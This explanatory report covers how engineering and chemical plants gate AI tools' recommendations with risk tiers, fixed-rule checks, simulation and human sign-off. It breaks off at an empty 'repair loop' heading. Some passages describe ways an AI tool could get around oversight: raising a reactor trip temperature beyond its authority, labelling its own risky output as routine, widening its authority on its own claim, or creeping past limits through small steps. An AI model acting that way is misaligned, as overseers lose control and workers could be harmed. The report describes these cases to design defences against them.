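# Hard constraints and human review for AI recommendations in engineering and manufacturing

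## What is being checked, and where it can be stopped

Engineering firms and factories have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that propose specific actions and design choices, such as a wall thickness for a bracket, a temperature for a reactor, new code for a robot, or the acceptance or rejection of a weld. A recommendation is one such proposal, including its parameters and the reasons the tool gives for it. Carrying out a bad recommendation can injure people or ruin a product, so companies place gates between a recommendation and its execution. A gate is a point where a rule, a device or a person releases a recommendation, rejects it, or sends it to someone for a decision.

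Most kinds of gate are older than AI tools. Plants already had operating limits, emergency trips and signed drawings when engineers made every proposal. Tools that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are hard to fit into these arrangements. *DUCTILE* (2026), which describes one such tool in product development, points out that they are probabilistic, that their reasoning cannot be formally verified, and that they can produce incorrect outputs.

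### What the tools propose

Much of the AI work on the design side is called inverse design. It starts from the desired performance and searches for a shape, material or process setting that delivers it, whereas an engineer ordinarily picks a shape and calculates how it will perform. *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Engineers fix the objective, variables and constraints, then collect experiments or simulation runs and train a fast approximate model on them. A search algorithm then tests candidates on that model, or a generative model maps the desired properties directly to a design. The paper describes the last step, validation against an experiment or a detailed simulation, as something the design "may" undergo.

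The data are the weak point because plants, for practical and economic reasons, mostly run experiments within the settings they already use. A model can fit the results closely and still be wrong slightly outside those settings, which is where the search for a better design tends to lead.

Language models have widened what a tool can propose. Lee and colleagues cite systems that write editable code for computer-aided design (CAD) from a text or a sketch. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes agents, meaning language models that call other software and work through several steps on their own. They change CAD parameters, start simulations, interpret the results, record whether a design has passed verification, and advance the product baseline, the agreed version of the product data. All of these steps happen in software, but other engineers will build on a "verified"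 entry, so in design the harmful act can be a database entry made months before anyone cuts a part. The tool in *DUCTILE* has a narrower job. It runs calculations in software that engineers have already verified, and engineers review and sign off the result.

In production, AI can propose machine settings. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* gives the examples of adjusting injection pressure to reduce rejects and welding temperature to make joints stronger. *AgentAM* (2026) presents an agent that proposes settings for laser powder bed fusion, a kind of metal 3D printing in which poor settings cause spatter and defects in the part. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) lists revising a production schedule after an equipment fault among the tasks for agents. Camera systems inspect weld seams, castings and circuit boards and decide whether to accept or reject them. The OECD includes high rates of false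 positives and false negatives among the reported difficulties.

Control code is a less settled case. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on engineers at a company who programmed industrial robots with and without an agent over two days. They were no faster with the agent, and their programs worked no better, but the code written with it followed the company's programming standards more closely on the second day than on the first.

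### How far such tools are in use

Official counts show that few manufacturers use AI, and even fewer use it in production. In the European Union, 10.6% of manufacturing firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024, up from about 7% in 2021. Only 2.8% used it to optimise production processes, a category in which the OECD includes predictive maintenance, quality control and autonomous robots. Data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives newer figures for the whole economy: 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, and 40% did in professional and scientific services, which include engineering. That group also includes consultancies and research firms, so the 40% is at most weak evidence that design offices use AI more than production lines do.

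American figures show the same pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of all firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. For manufacturers alone, *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, an analysis of the Bureau's data by the software vendor Digit, reports a rise from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. A factory whose sales office drafts e-mails with a chatbot now counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a more detailed supplement to the same survey, to which about one business in ten responded. It found that production was among the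 functions where firms using AI were least likely to apply it, far behind sales and marketing at 52%.

Other counts differ so much that they must be measuring different things. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.8% of US plants reported some AI use in 2021, in a compulsory survey of about 28,500 establishments. The figure was far lower when plants were weighted by how intensively they used AI. In China, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026, for the Xinhua news agency) reported that AI had reached 34.2% of "key scenarios" in manufacturing in the first half of 2026, while 10.6% of the larger manufacturers used large models. Vendors' surveys run higher still. Rootstock, which sells software to manufacturers, claims in *Manufacturing Tech Survey Reveals Progress in AI Adoption & Digital Transformation* that 94% of manufacturers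 use some form of AI, which is hard to reconcile with any of the official figures.

Doubts about whether agents' work can be checked seem to hold back deployment more than doubts about what agents can do. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software engineering and found that the agents could do more than the companies could verify well enough to deploy. *AgentAM* cites interviews with more than 30 companies in which reliability, verification and auditability ranked ahead of model capability. According to the trade publication TechTarget, industrial agents for now mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, while conventional systems control the machinery.

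### One recommendation, from proposal to valve

The example used throughout is an invented chemical plant that runs a stirred-tank reactor. The reaction gives off heat, which is carried away by coolant in a jacket around the tank. An AI tool reads the plant's sensors and makes 1,000 recommendations a month about the reactor's settings, such as feed rate, temperature and coolant flow. Fifty of these are harmful, meaning that carrying them out would hurt someone, damage equipment or spoil a batch. The other 950 are sound, but nobody at the plant knows in advance which are which. The numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not an estimate of how often real tools go wrong.

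Suppose the tool recommends raising the feed from 4.0 to 4.6 cubic metres an hour, giving spare cooling capacity in the jacket as the reason. The first gate determines which later gates apply, based on how bad the outcome could be and on the tool's authority level, which is what the tool may do with its own proposal. The next gate checks the recommendation against fixed rules, such as a maximum feed rate at a given coolant temperature. If it breaks no rule, it goes on to a confidence threshold. A person has to decide if the tool's own confidence, or a second model's rating of the proposal, falls below a chosen score. The recommendation then waits in a review queue until an operator or a process engineer has looked at it. For more serious changes, a named and qualified person finally signs it off and takes responsibility for it.

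A number in the control system changes only after that, and some plants have another check where the change enters the system. Pakala and Diedrich (2024) explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* that conventional plant automation is a closed structure, and that adding new technology to it would mean modifying or replacing existing equipment and control software. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has therefore drawn up an architecture that leaves the core controls as they are and connects optimisation software from outside. Requests from that software to the core controls go through a check called Verification of Request. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* announced NAMUR's detailed recommendations for running such systems.

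The last check is on the reactor, where a temperature switch wired separately from the control system shuts the feed valve at a set temperature, regardless of what feed rate was recommended, who approved it, or why. Many design changes have no equivalent safeguard. No switch trips when a bracket's wall is too thin, so prototype tests or inspection of the first parts have to catch the flaw.

Few recommendations go through all of these gates, because sorting lets the harmless ones skip some. But the sequence protects the plant only if there is no other path to the valve. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It lists bypassed safety processes and the drift of process models over time among the significant risks of bringing AI into systems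 that run physical equipment.

### A correct diagnosis and an unsafe action

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating the advice that language models give in industrial plants. It argues that a model can understand what is going wrong in a plant and still propose the wrong remedy, so the two abilities need separate tests. Its example is the loss of cooling in a reactor like the invented one.

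The heat the reaction gives off rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while the heat the jacket removes rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between reactor and coolant. Past a certain point, the reactor heats itself faster than the jacket can cool it, which leaves little room for error. Misra and colleagues name four ways in which the tool's recommendation can be wrong even when it has correctly concluded that cooling has failed.

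- The action breaks a procedure. The tool proposes restarting the coolant pump and leaves out a mandatory check of the pump's isolation valves.
- It rests on a bad measurement. The tool works out how far to cut the feed from a flow meter that has stuck at a high reading, and the cut is too small.
- It exceeds the tool's authority. The tool raises the trip temperature to win time, which only a named engineer may do.
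- It comes too late. A cut in feed that would have held the temperature two minutes after the failure may achieve nothing after ten.

An evaluator who checks only whether the tool named the right fault will miss all of these problems. Diagnosis requires recognising a pattern in the sensor readings. Choosing an action also requires knowing the procedures, the state of the instruments, who has authority over what, and how much time is left, and the tool may not have received all of this information.

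A tool can also recommend a proper action without a firm diagnosis. If it cannot tell a failed pump from a blocked pipe, it may recommend holding the current state, checking a reading or calling the shift supervisor, and Misra and colleagues count these as proper actions when the evidence is poor. They therefore have the tool fill in a structured record with the action and its parameters, the diagnosis, the evidence and its sources, the checks already made, the tool's authority and confidence, and how to recover if the action fails. Fixed checks then run on that record. The framework's first release covers a reactor and a distillation column. How often a right diagnosis comes with a wrong action is still unknown, and the framework's developers list measuring this as future work.

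*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) describes a related fault in agents that build simulation models of factories. The agents had hardly any trouble operating the software, but the silent errors that remained came from misreading the specification. A gate that only tests whether the model runs would miss all of those errors, so someone has to compare the model's behaviour with what the customer asked for.

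### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

Any gate can make two kinds of error. It can pass a harmful recommendation, which becomes an escape if all the other gates also pass it and it takes effect. It can also block a sound recommendation, which is a false rejection.

With the same information, a gate can usually block fewer sound recommendations only by letting more harmful ones through, and vice versa. For example, a gate might give each recommendation a risk score and block everything above a limit. Suppose sound recommendations score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The two distributions overlap, so any limit will block some sound recommendations and let some harmful ones through.

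| Limit: block above a score of | Harmful recommendations passed | Sound recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0 | 2% | 50% |

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both at once requires information that better separates the scores of harmful and good recommendations, such as a second temperature sensor or a more exact model of the reaction. If harmful recommendations scored 3 on average instead of 2, a limit of 1.5 would bring both error rates down to about 7%. Fixed rules and human reviewers face the same trade-off even when nobody writes down a score. For example, an engineer who becomes stricter after an accident will also reject more good proposals.

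False rejections usually waste only time and output, but sometimes doing nothing is the worst option available. For example, if a reactor has lost its cooling and the tool correctly proposes stopping the feed, a check that blocks the proposal leaves the reactor heating up.

### Rule or judgement

Where to set the limit depends partly on who sets it and when. Engineers can write a rule months ahead, with the calculations in front of them and no batch waiting. The rule then applies the same way on every shift, but it covers only what they foresaw. A person who decides at the time can see that the plant fitted a larger heat exchanger last week and that the old feed limit no longer makes sense. But that person may be tired or rushed, and may approve a harmful change because the AI's explanation is well written.

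A company can settle this separately for each rule. It can make the rule a hard constraint, which nobody in the normal workflow can override, or an overridable rule, which an authorised person can set aside, usually with a recorded reason. It can also write no rule and leave the matter to a reviewer. For the reactor, someone has to make that choice for the maximum feed rate, the trip temperature and every other setting the tool may change. The central question is which decisions to fix in rules beforehand and which to leave to a person at the time. The answer depends largely on whether engineers can describe the harmful cases in advance, in quantities the plant can measure, and on how well the reviewer handles the remaining cases.

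## Sorting recommendations by consequence and authority

Sorting comes first because it decides how much checking a recommendation gets. Sending every proposal to a senior engineer would soon create a very long queue, while sending none would leave the plant entirely dependent on its fixed rules and trip switches. The plant therefore assigns each recommendation to a tier, based on what could happen if it is wrong, before anyone evaluates it. Later gates cannot correct a sorting mistake. If five of the reactor's 50 harmful recommendations are put into a tier without human review, even a perfect reviewer will catch at most 45.

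### What decides the tier

Severity is the worst outcome that could credibly follow from a wrong recommendation. Engineers use the worst outcome rather than the most likely one because a change that usually does no harm could still kill someone.

The reversibility of a change should be judged together with how soon it could cause harm. An operator can turn a feed rate back down but cannot put metal back on a part that a machine has cut too thin. Even a reversible change is permanent in practice if it causes harm after two minutes and the operator checks that screen every ten. In ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues therefore use the engineers' description of the plant to set how far ahead to look for consequences, so the tool cannot leave out delayed harm by shortening that period.

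Novelty matters because it makes the severity estimate doubtful. Quality Digest's (2020) account of risk analysis in car manufacturing treats the words "new", "changed" and "different" as warnings that a process may fail in new ways. A feed rate the plant has never run is new in this sense, even if the pipes and pumps are old.

The last input is the quality of the data behind the recommendation. That data may include readings that are an hour old or come from a stuck meter. Misra and colleagues judge evidence by its source, so the tool cannot make a reading trustworthy by calling it reliable.

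One simple way to combine these answers is to let severity set the starting tier. A bad answer on any of the other four inputs then moves the recommendation up one tier, and good answers never move it down. This method avoids a well-known error of numerical scores, though it may look cruder.

### Why multiplied scores mislead

Factories have long ranked risks with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each from 1 to 10 on three scales: severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch). Ten is the worst rating on each scale. The traditional way to rank the results is to multiply the ratings:

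risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A failure that may kill someone but rarely happens can score 100 (10 × 2 × 5), the same as a moderate fault that happens more often (4 × 5 × 5). Twelve combinations of ratings give 100, with severities ranging from 1 to 10.

The ratings are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A severity of 10 then counts as two and a half times a severity of 4, which is meaningless when the 10 stands for a death. Low ratings on the other scales can also offset the high severity. Some customers have required suppliers to act on every score above a set threshold. With a threshold of 100, improving the detection rating of the potentially fatal failure from 5 to 4 lowers its score to 80 and takes it off the list. In an attempt to fix this, earlier manuals required attention to any severity of 9 or 10 regardless of the score, according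 to Quality Digest.

The remedy is to look at severity first. The 2019 joint handbook from AIAG and VDA, the American and German car industry associations, does this by replacing the multiplication with a table. The team looks up severity, then occurrence, then detection, and reads off an "action priority" of high, medium or low. If the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or document why the existing ones are enough. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the company decides. In the version of the table printed in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022), the potentially fatal failure is rated medium and the moderate fault low.

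Barsalou also compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. The table gave 3,199 of them a high priority. A rule requiring work at a risk priority number of 100 or more would have missed 249 of these and included 625 combinations that the table rated low. The ratings were random, so the proportions in a real factory will differ.

Practice has changed slowly. AIAG's manual for machinery (2012) already advised against using the risk priority number as the main measure of risk and against setting thresholds on it. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) states that the action priority replaces the number. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another widely used standard, also introduced the action priority, but Barsalou notes that it still lets companies use either method. Ford began accepting the joint handbook's format on 30 September 2024, according to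 IATF (2024), the car industry's task force on quality standards.

Even the new table is too lenient for sorting AI recommendations. If the detection rating of the potentially fatal failure improves from 5 to 4, its priority drops from medium to low, and nobody has to act. That may be reasonable for a machine with a tested sensor. But for an AI recommendation, the detection rating would measure how well the later gates catch errors, and the tier determines which of those gates apply. It would be circular for a plant to skip human review because a reviewer would probably catch the error. Occurrence is hardly a better guide, since a new tool has no track record. Severity alone should therefore set the starting tier.

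Quality Digest reports that, under the handbook, human inspection can never get a detection rating better than 6. So when a potentially fatal failure has an occurrence rating of 2 or 3, human inspection cannot bring its priority down to low.

### What the tool may do with its proposal

A plant must also decide how much the tool may do by itself. Misra and colleagues distinguish three authority levels.

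- **Advisory.** The tool may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest calling someone. It may not issue an instruction that the plant could execute directly.
- **Supervised.** It may propose corrective actions within limits, for a person to approve, once the conditions in the procedure are met.
- **Constrained autonomous.** It may choose only from a predefined set of actions within a set operating range, and the safety gates and limits of authority remain hard boundaries.

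Authority may narrow during an episode because the evidence has become unreliable, the plant is in an abnormal state, or site policy requires it. It cannot widen on the strength of the tool's own claim that it needs to do more. Suppose the reactor tool may normally adjust the coolant flow within a range, and the flow meter starts to disagree with the temperature readings. The tool drops to the supervised level, and an operator approves each adjustment. It stays at that level even if it then recommends a much larger adjustment as the only way to save the batch. If the restriction turns out to be needless, the plant usually loses some time, but widening the tool's authority would remove a check when there is reason to doubt its assessment of the plant. In one of the framework's test cases, on a distillation column, the tool likewise lacks the authority to act, and the correct response is to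 call someone who has it.

A plant cannot sort recommendations by the AI tool's authority instead of the severity of their consequences. National Law Review recommends three tiers for AI in manufacturing, from tools that advise to tools that act alone, and considers standard validation and periodic review sufficient for the advisory tier. But raising a reactor's trip temperature is equally dangerous whether the tool enters the new value or an engineer enters it on the tool's advice. The scheme also classifies whole systems, as legal risk classes do. The same tool may propose both a small coolant adjustment and a new trip temperature, so the plant has to sort each recommendation separately.

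### Four tiers and five recommendations

The following illustrative scheme covers the invented reactor and a few other cases. The highest permitted authority falls as the possible harm rises.

| Tier | Worst outcome if wrong | Highest authority level | Gates before it takes effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting aid | Lost time | Constrained autonomous | The user reads it; someone audits a sample | Sketch three bracket shapes for a concept meeting |
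| 2. Routine adjustment | Some scrap or a short stoppage | Constrained autonomous | Fixed rules; confidence threshold, below which a person decides | Raise injection pressure by 2%, within the range already run |
| 3. Significant change | Lost batch, damaged equipment or faulty products | Supervised | Fixed rules; review by an engineer at any level of confidence | Raise the reactor feed from 4.0 to 4.6 cubic metres an hour |
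| 4. Safety-critical change | Injury or death, or a weaker safeguard | Advisory | Fixed rules; formal change procedure; engineer's review; sign-off by a named, qualified person | Thin the wall of a bracket that holds a brake line; inspect every tenth safety-critical weld instead of every one |

The feed increase is in tier 3 on the assumption that the plant's engineers have calculated that the jacket can remove the heat from a feed of up to 5.0 cubic metres an hour at the present coolant temperature, and that the plant ran at 4.7 last summer. The worst credible outcome is then a spoiled batch. If the plant had never run above 4.2, novelty would move the recommendation to tier 4. The temperature switch on the feed valve does not affect the tier, because recommendations should be sorted without assuming that a later safeguard will work.

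A recommended bracket shape can belong in the lowest tier if it is only a sketch for a meeting, or in the highest if it thins the wall of a brake part, which could injure a driver months later. Car companies already mark such parts. SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) describes an inverted triangle that Ford puts on drawings beside the numbers of parts that may affect safe driving or legal compliance. Sorting software can check for that mark without analyzing the part itself.

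The weld recommendation would remove nine in ten inspections, though it can look like paperwork because no weld changes. SMP Automotive passes along a requirement that suppliers get approval before they change inspection frequencies.

The table puts a proposal to stop the feed after a loss of cooling in tier 3, because a wrong stop could spoil the batch. The proposal then has to wait for an engineer, which is a poor fit for an emergency. A plant can avoid this delay by approving in advance a short list of actions that move the process toward a safe state, with the conditions for each. The tool gains no extra authority in the emergency, because people have already approved these actions.

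### How sorting goes wrong

Small changes can add up even when none of them looks serious. Suppose the plant puts every feed increase of up to 2% in tier 2. If a tool recommends 2% more each day, the feed rises from 4.0 to about 4.9 in ten days, and the twelfth increase takes it past 5.0, the most the jacket can handle. Unless a fixed rule limits the feed, this can happen without an engineer seeing the trend. The plant can prevent this by measuring each change from the last value a person approved. If it allows 5% above that value, the limit is 4.2 and the third increase goes to an engineer. The plant should also consider changes together, since slightly more feed and slightly less coolant use up the same cooling margin.

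Sorting also fails if a tool classifies its own output. A tool that underestimates the heat from a reaction may recommend too high a feed and also label the increase routine, so the same error creates the hazard and reduces the review. It is safer for separate software to read the equipment number and the size of the change, then look up the tier in a list that engineers maintain. If the software cannot identify the equipment or read the record, the recommendation should go to the highest tier.

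The third problem is pressure from people. A Tier 4 review may take days, and the production manager wants the extra output this week. Someone can avoid the review without falsifying anything by describing a new alloy as equivalent to the old one or a new setting as a correction. The proposal then never reaches the engineer who would have objected.

A plant could test its sorting by adapting an exercise that Ford requires of its suppliers and SMP Automotive calls a reverse FMEA. When new production equipment is running, design and process engineers work with operators to make bad parts on purpose and defeat the error-proofing. The plant would instead try to get a dangerous recommendation sorted into tier 1 or 2 by splitting it into steps or rewording it.

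### Management of change

Plants that handle hazardous chemicals already have a procedure for much of this, called management of change. Washington Administrative Code's *Management of change*, which follows the US federal rule closely, requires employers to settle five matters before any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
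- the necessary changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

Employers must also inform and train the workers whose jobs the change affects. According to *Managing process changes*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, sites covered by the UK's major accident hazard rules need similar written procedures.

Each requirement makes a sorting failure less likely. A written technical basis exposes gradual drift, as long as the plant compares the new value with the original design rather than the previous setting. A time limit keeps a temporary change from becoming permanent unnoticed. A second, more detailed rule in the Washington Administrative Code extends the procedure to temporary repairs and requires employers to document any new or worsened hazard beforehand. Under the authorisation requirement, the company decides who may approve a change, so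 the tool cannot approve its own.

The procedure has a gap where people are under the most pressure to choose a lower tier. It exempts a "replacement in kind", which OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. OSHA (2006) confirmed in a letter of interpretation that the management-of-change rule does not require a file proving that a replacement was in kind, although another part of the standard requires information about the equipment. A wrong decision to use the exemption may therefore go unrecorded. ISHN reports that maintenance and repair, where such replacements are common, are also among the areas where OSHA often finds that companies break the rule. A plant can close the gap by recording the reason for every tier assignment, including the lowest, and having someone with no production target check a sample.

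AI tools also complicate what counts as a change. On a plain reading, a new setting within the approved operating range alters neither the equipment nor the procedure, so a tool could adjust the feed a hundred times without triggering a review. The plant then has to put the range itself, and the total drift it allows, under management of change. The tool can change too. National Law Review warns that vendors update their models, often without explicit notice, and an updated model may behave differently within the same limits. If the plant treats each update as a change in technology, someone has to examine the new version before the tool regains its previous authority.

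## Checking a recommendation against fixed rules before release

Once a recommendation has a tier, software can check its proposed values against rules that engineers wrote in advance. Before anything changes on the reactor, the software blocks the recommendation if the values break a rule and releases it otherwise.

### Six checks in order

One example is the proposal to raise the reactor's feed from 4.0 to 4.6 cubic metres an hour. The rules below, like the plant, are invented.

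| Check | Example of a rule | Result for the feed proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, well-formed record | Every field has a value, and the equipment number exists | Passes |
| Units and ranges | Feed in cubic metres an hour, between 2 and 6 | 4.6: passes |
| Valid and recent evidence | Readings at most 60 seconds old, from sensors without a fault flag | 20 seconds: passes |
| Permitted action | The tool may propose changes to feed and coolant, but not to trip temperatures | Passes |
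| Procedures and design limits | Feed at most 5.0 at the present coolant temperature; spare coolant pump ready | Passes |
| Simulated consequences | Reactor stays below 90 °C for two hours after the change | Peak of 86 °C: passes |

The order matters because each check relies on the ones before it. If a simulation starts from an hour-old temperature, engineers can't rely on its results for the reactor as it is now. Simulation is also the slowest check, so it makes sense to run it last.

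Correct formatting is weak evidence that a recommendation is sound. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, tested a language model that turns an operator's request into settings for four simulated lines where robots sort surgical instruments. All 12 outputs they checked for format passed, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. For example, when an operator asked about one line, the system returned general settings instead of that line's record.

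Checking units and ranges is simple, but someone has to write down each limit. If the tool recommends a feed rate of 4.6 cubic metres an hour and the control system reads the number as litres a minute, the feed drops to about 0.3 cubic metres an hour. Ko and Lin gave their system eight invalid requests, including a negative output target and an unknown instrument. It stopped seven but let through a target for production line "−2", because nothing in the software ruled out negative line numbers.

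The evidence check verifies where each number came from. D'Souza, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models*, also limit the information the model can use. To write one step of an assembly manual, the model receives only that step's parts, quantities and torques, and it may not state any others. A reviewer must clear every warning before anyone can export the manual. The researchers have shown this on a single product with six parts.

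Rules about permitted actions and procedures cover things that no sensor measures, such as who may change a trip temperature or which pump must be ready first. For a bracket, these rules include the design code, which sets a minimum wall thickness for a given load.

A recommendation can pass all of these checks and still do harm, which is the reason to simulate it. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of language models that operate simulated chemical processes, notes that a command may name a real controller and stay within its range but still make the process worse or trigger an emergency trip.

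### Limits and scores

The rule for release is strict. Let x be the recommendation with all its values, and let each function g measure how far x exceeds one limit:

release x only if g₁(x) ≤ 0, g₂(x) ≤ 0, …, gₙ(x) ≤ 0

For the maximum feed, g is the proposed feed minus 5.0, which gives 4.6 − 5.0 = −0.4. For a minimum coolant flow of 12, g is 12 minus the actual flow. For a yes-or-no rule, such as requiring the spare pump to be ready, g is 0 if the pump is ready and 1 if it is not. These quantities can have different units because the software never adds them.

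A weighted score does add them up. Suppose the pressure limit is 6.0 bar and a plant rates proposals by this formula:

score = 0.7 × efficiency + 0.3 × pressure rating

The pressure rating is 100 up to the limit and loses 5 points for every 0.1 bar above it.

| Proposal | Pressure | Efficiency | Pressure rating | Weighted score | g = pressure − 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 bar | 80 | 100 | 86.0 | −0.2: release |
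| B | 6.6 bar | 96 | 70 | 88.2 | +0.6: block |

Proposal B wins on the score although it exceeds the pressure limit by 10%. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 would put A ahead, at 88.0 to 85.6. But a proposal with B's efficiency at 6.2 bar would then score 93.6 and beat A. Different weights only change how much efficiency is needed to offset a given excess pressure, so a small enough excess can always be offset.

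Scores are still useful for choosing among proposals that break no limit. If two feed rates are both safe, the plant may as well take the more efficient one.

### ADMITBench's seven tiers

ADMITBench, the evaluation framework for industrial advice, applies limits first and then scores. In their white-paper draft of August 2026, Misra and colleagues define seven tiers, which are stages of checking unrelated to the risk tiers used for sorting.

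| Tier | What it examines | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| T0 Record integrity | Required fields, data types and identifiers; whether the record fits the plant's safety case, a structured account of its hazards and safeguards | Failure blocks |
| T1 Evidence and state | Whether the data exist, come from a known source, are recent, and agree with the state of the plant | Failure blocks |
| T2 Hazard understanding | Whether the record addresses the relevant hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else | Failure blocks |
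| T3 Admissible action | Authority, type of action, procedure, preconditions, reversibility, recovery, and duty to call someone | Failure blocks |
| T4 Physical consequences | Whether the process stays within safe limits over a set period, including the effect of delay | Failure blocks |
| T5 Usefulness | Which of the admissible actions is preferable | Ranks only |
| T6 Audit trail | Whether a reviewer can reconstruct the verdict | Records only |

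T2 requires only enough understanding of the hazard to support the proposed action, not a full diagnosis. The tool's explanation helps reviewers and people looking for faults, but it cannot override a record's failure at a blocking tier.

If a record fails any of T0 to T4, it gets no overall score. If it passes all five, the evaluator computes

A = 0.15 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.20 s₃ + 0.30 s₄ + 0.20 s₅

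where each s is a score between 0 and 1 for the tier with that number. T0 and T6 contribute nothing. The evaluator returns "None" for a blocked record, and not zero, because a zero would still place the record on the same scale as the admissible ones and would enter any average. Misra and colleagues present the weights as settings of this release, and they ask evaluators to publish the separate tier results and to test how far other weights change the comparison. Reports should also list every failed check, since a record that fails on old data may have exceeded the tool's authority as well.

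A separate profile holds the knowledge about a particular plant in four files: a manifest, a map of the plant's states and equipment, the safety case, and a set of procedures and test cases. The first release has one profile for the reactor and one for the distillation column. Since no language model acts as the main judge in T0 to T4, the same record, profile and software version always produce the same verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, because people wrote the engineering judgements in the profile.

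Misra and colleagues state the framework's limits. A pass means only that one record met one version of one profile. It does not certify the model or the plant as safe, approve deployment, or replace a hazard study. Both profiles come from the same project, so they are poor evidence that the method carries over to other plants. The release has no hidden test cases and does not measure how operators react to the advice. As a harder test, the developers propose the Tennessee Eastman process, a well-known simulated plant with several interacting units. If they have to change the common software to fit it, they will count that as evidence against the method's portability.

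ADMITBench evaluates advice offline and does not check it in a running plant. *OperAItor* comes closer to doing that. It compares five ways of approving a command for a simulated process: testing only whether the command can run, asking a second language model, predicting the result with a simulation, applying ADMITBench-style checks, and combining those checks with a projection of the consequences.

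### Simulating the consequences

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes structural checks from simulation checks. A structural check tests whether the named valves exist and whether the plant can reach the proposed state from its present one. A simulation check applies the action to a digital twin, a computer model of the plant, starting from the plant's present state. The action passes only if the simulated plant reaches a safe state in time and stays there, with limited exposure to unsafe conditions on the way and without exceeding what any valve or motor can deliver.

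Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, use a simulation to filter what a language model proposes. A roll-to-roll line unwinds a film, runs it over motor-driven rollers for printing or coating, and winds it up again. Uneven tension wrinkles the film or shifts it out of position. The model tunes a controller on a simulated line, looks at how the controller performs in operation, and proposes changes to its settings. The software tries each change in simulation and approves it only if all three of these conditions hold:

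- The motor torques, and the speed at which they change, stay within limits.
- A combined measure of tracking error, overshoot and settling time improves.
- The line stays within a tolerance of its targets even under the worst parameters in a chosen range.

The researchers ran the tests on a second simulation instead of the physical line. They deliberately gave the filter an inaccurate model, with a friction value of 10, for example, where the simulated line had 15. After two approved changes, the root-mean-square tension error fell from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for a standard predictive controller. When the film speed jumped tenfold, three changes cut the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for the standard controller.

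These figures show that the model can tune a controller with a fairly inaccurate simulation. Li and colleagues report tracking errors but not how many unsafe proposals the filter stopped or missed, so the figures don't measure how well the filter works as a safety check. Their claim that simulation "ensures zero unsafe deployments" is premature because they have not yet run tests on a physical line.

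The performance condition also brings back the problem of the weighted score, which combines newtons, per cent and seconds into one number without scaling them, so overshoot dominates when it is expressed in per cent. The chosen controller had a tension error of 0.38 newtons in simulation, an overshoot of 16.3% and a settling time of 1.6 seconds. A change that doubled the tension error but cut the overshoot to 14% would count as an improvement, and only the other two conditions could reject it. Separate limits on tension error, overshoot and settling time would avoid this.

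### Checking every possible order of events

Some hazards come from the order of events. For example, two robot arms may each do their job correctly and still collide because one starts too early. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) check plans for such errors before the robots move.

In one example, two arms bring a pin and a gear to a shared assembly station. The language model GPT-5 reads the product requirements and writes a list of tasks, including which tasks must finish before each one can start. Software turns this plan into a map of all the combined states the robots can reach. The safety rules are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. One rule is that the gear must not move until the pin has moved. Another kind of rule forbids two events from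 happening at once. The software turns each formula into a small state machine with a "violation" state, then searches every path the plan allows. If any path reaches the violation state, the plan fails.

This search covers every order of events in the model, not just the runs that someone chooses to simulate. Its drawback is computing time, which averaged 0.1 seconds in the smallest test, with two robots and 170 states, and 25 seconds in the largest, with four robots and 14,618 states. Twenty-five seconds is acceptable for planning an assembly job but could be too slow in an emergency.

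### The repair loop

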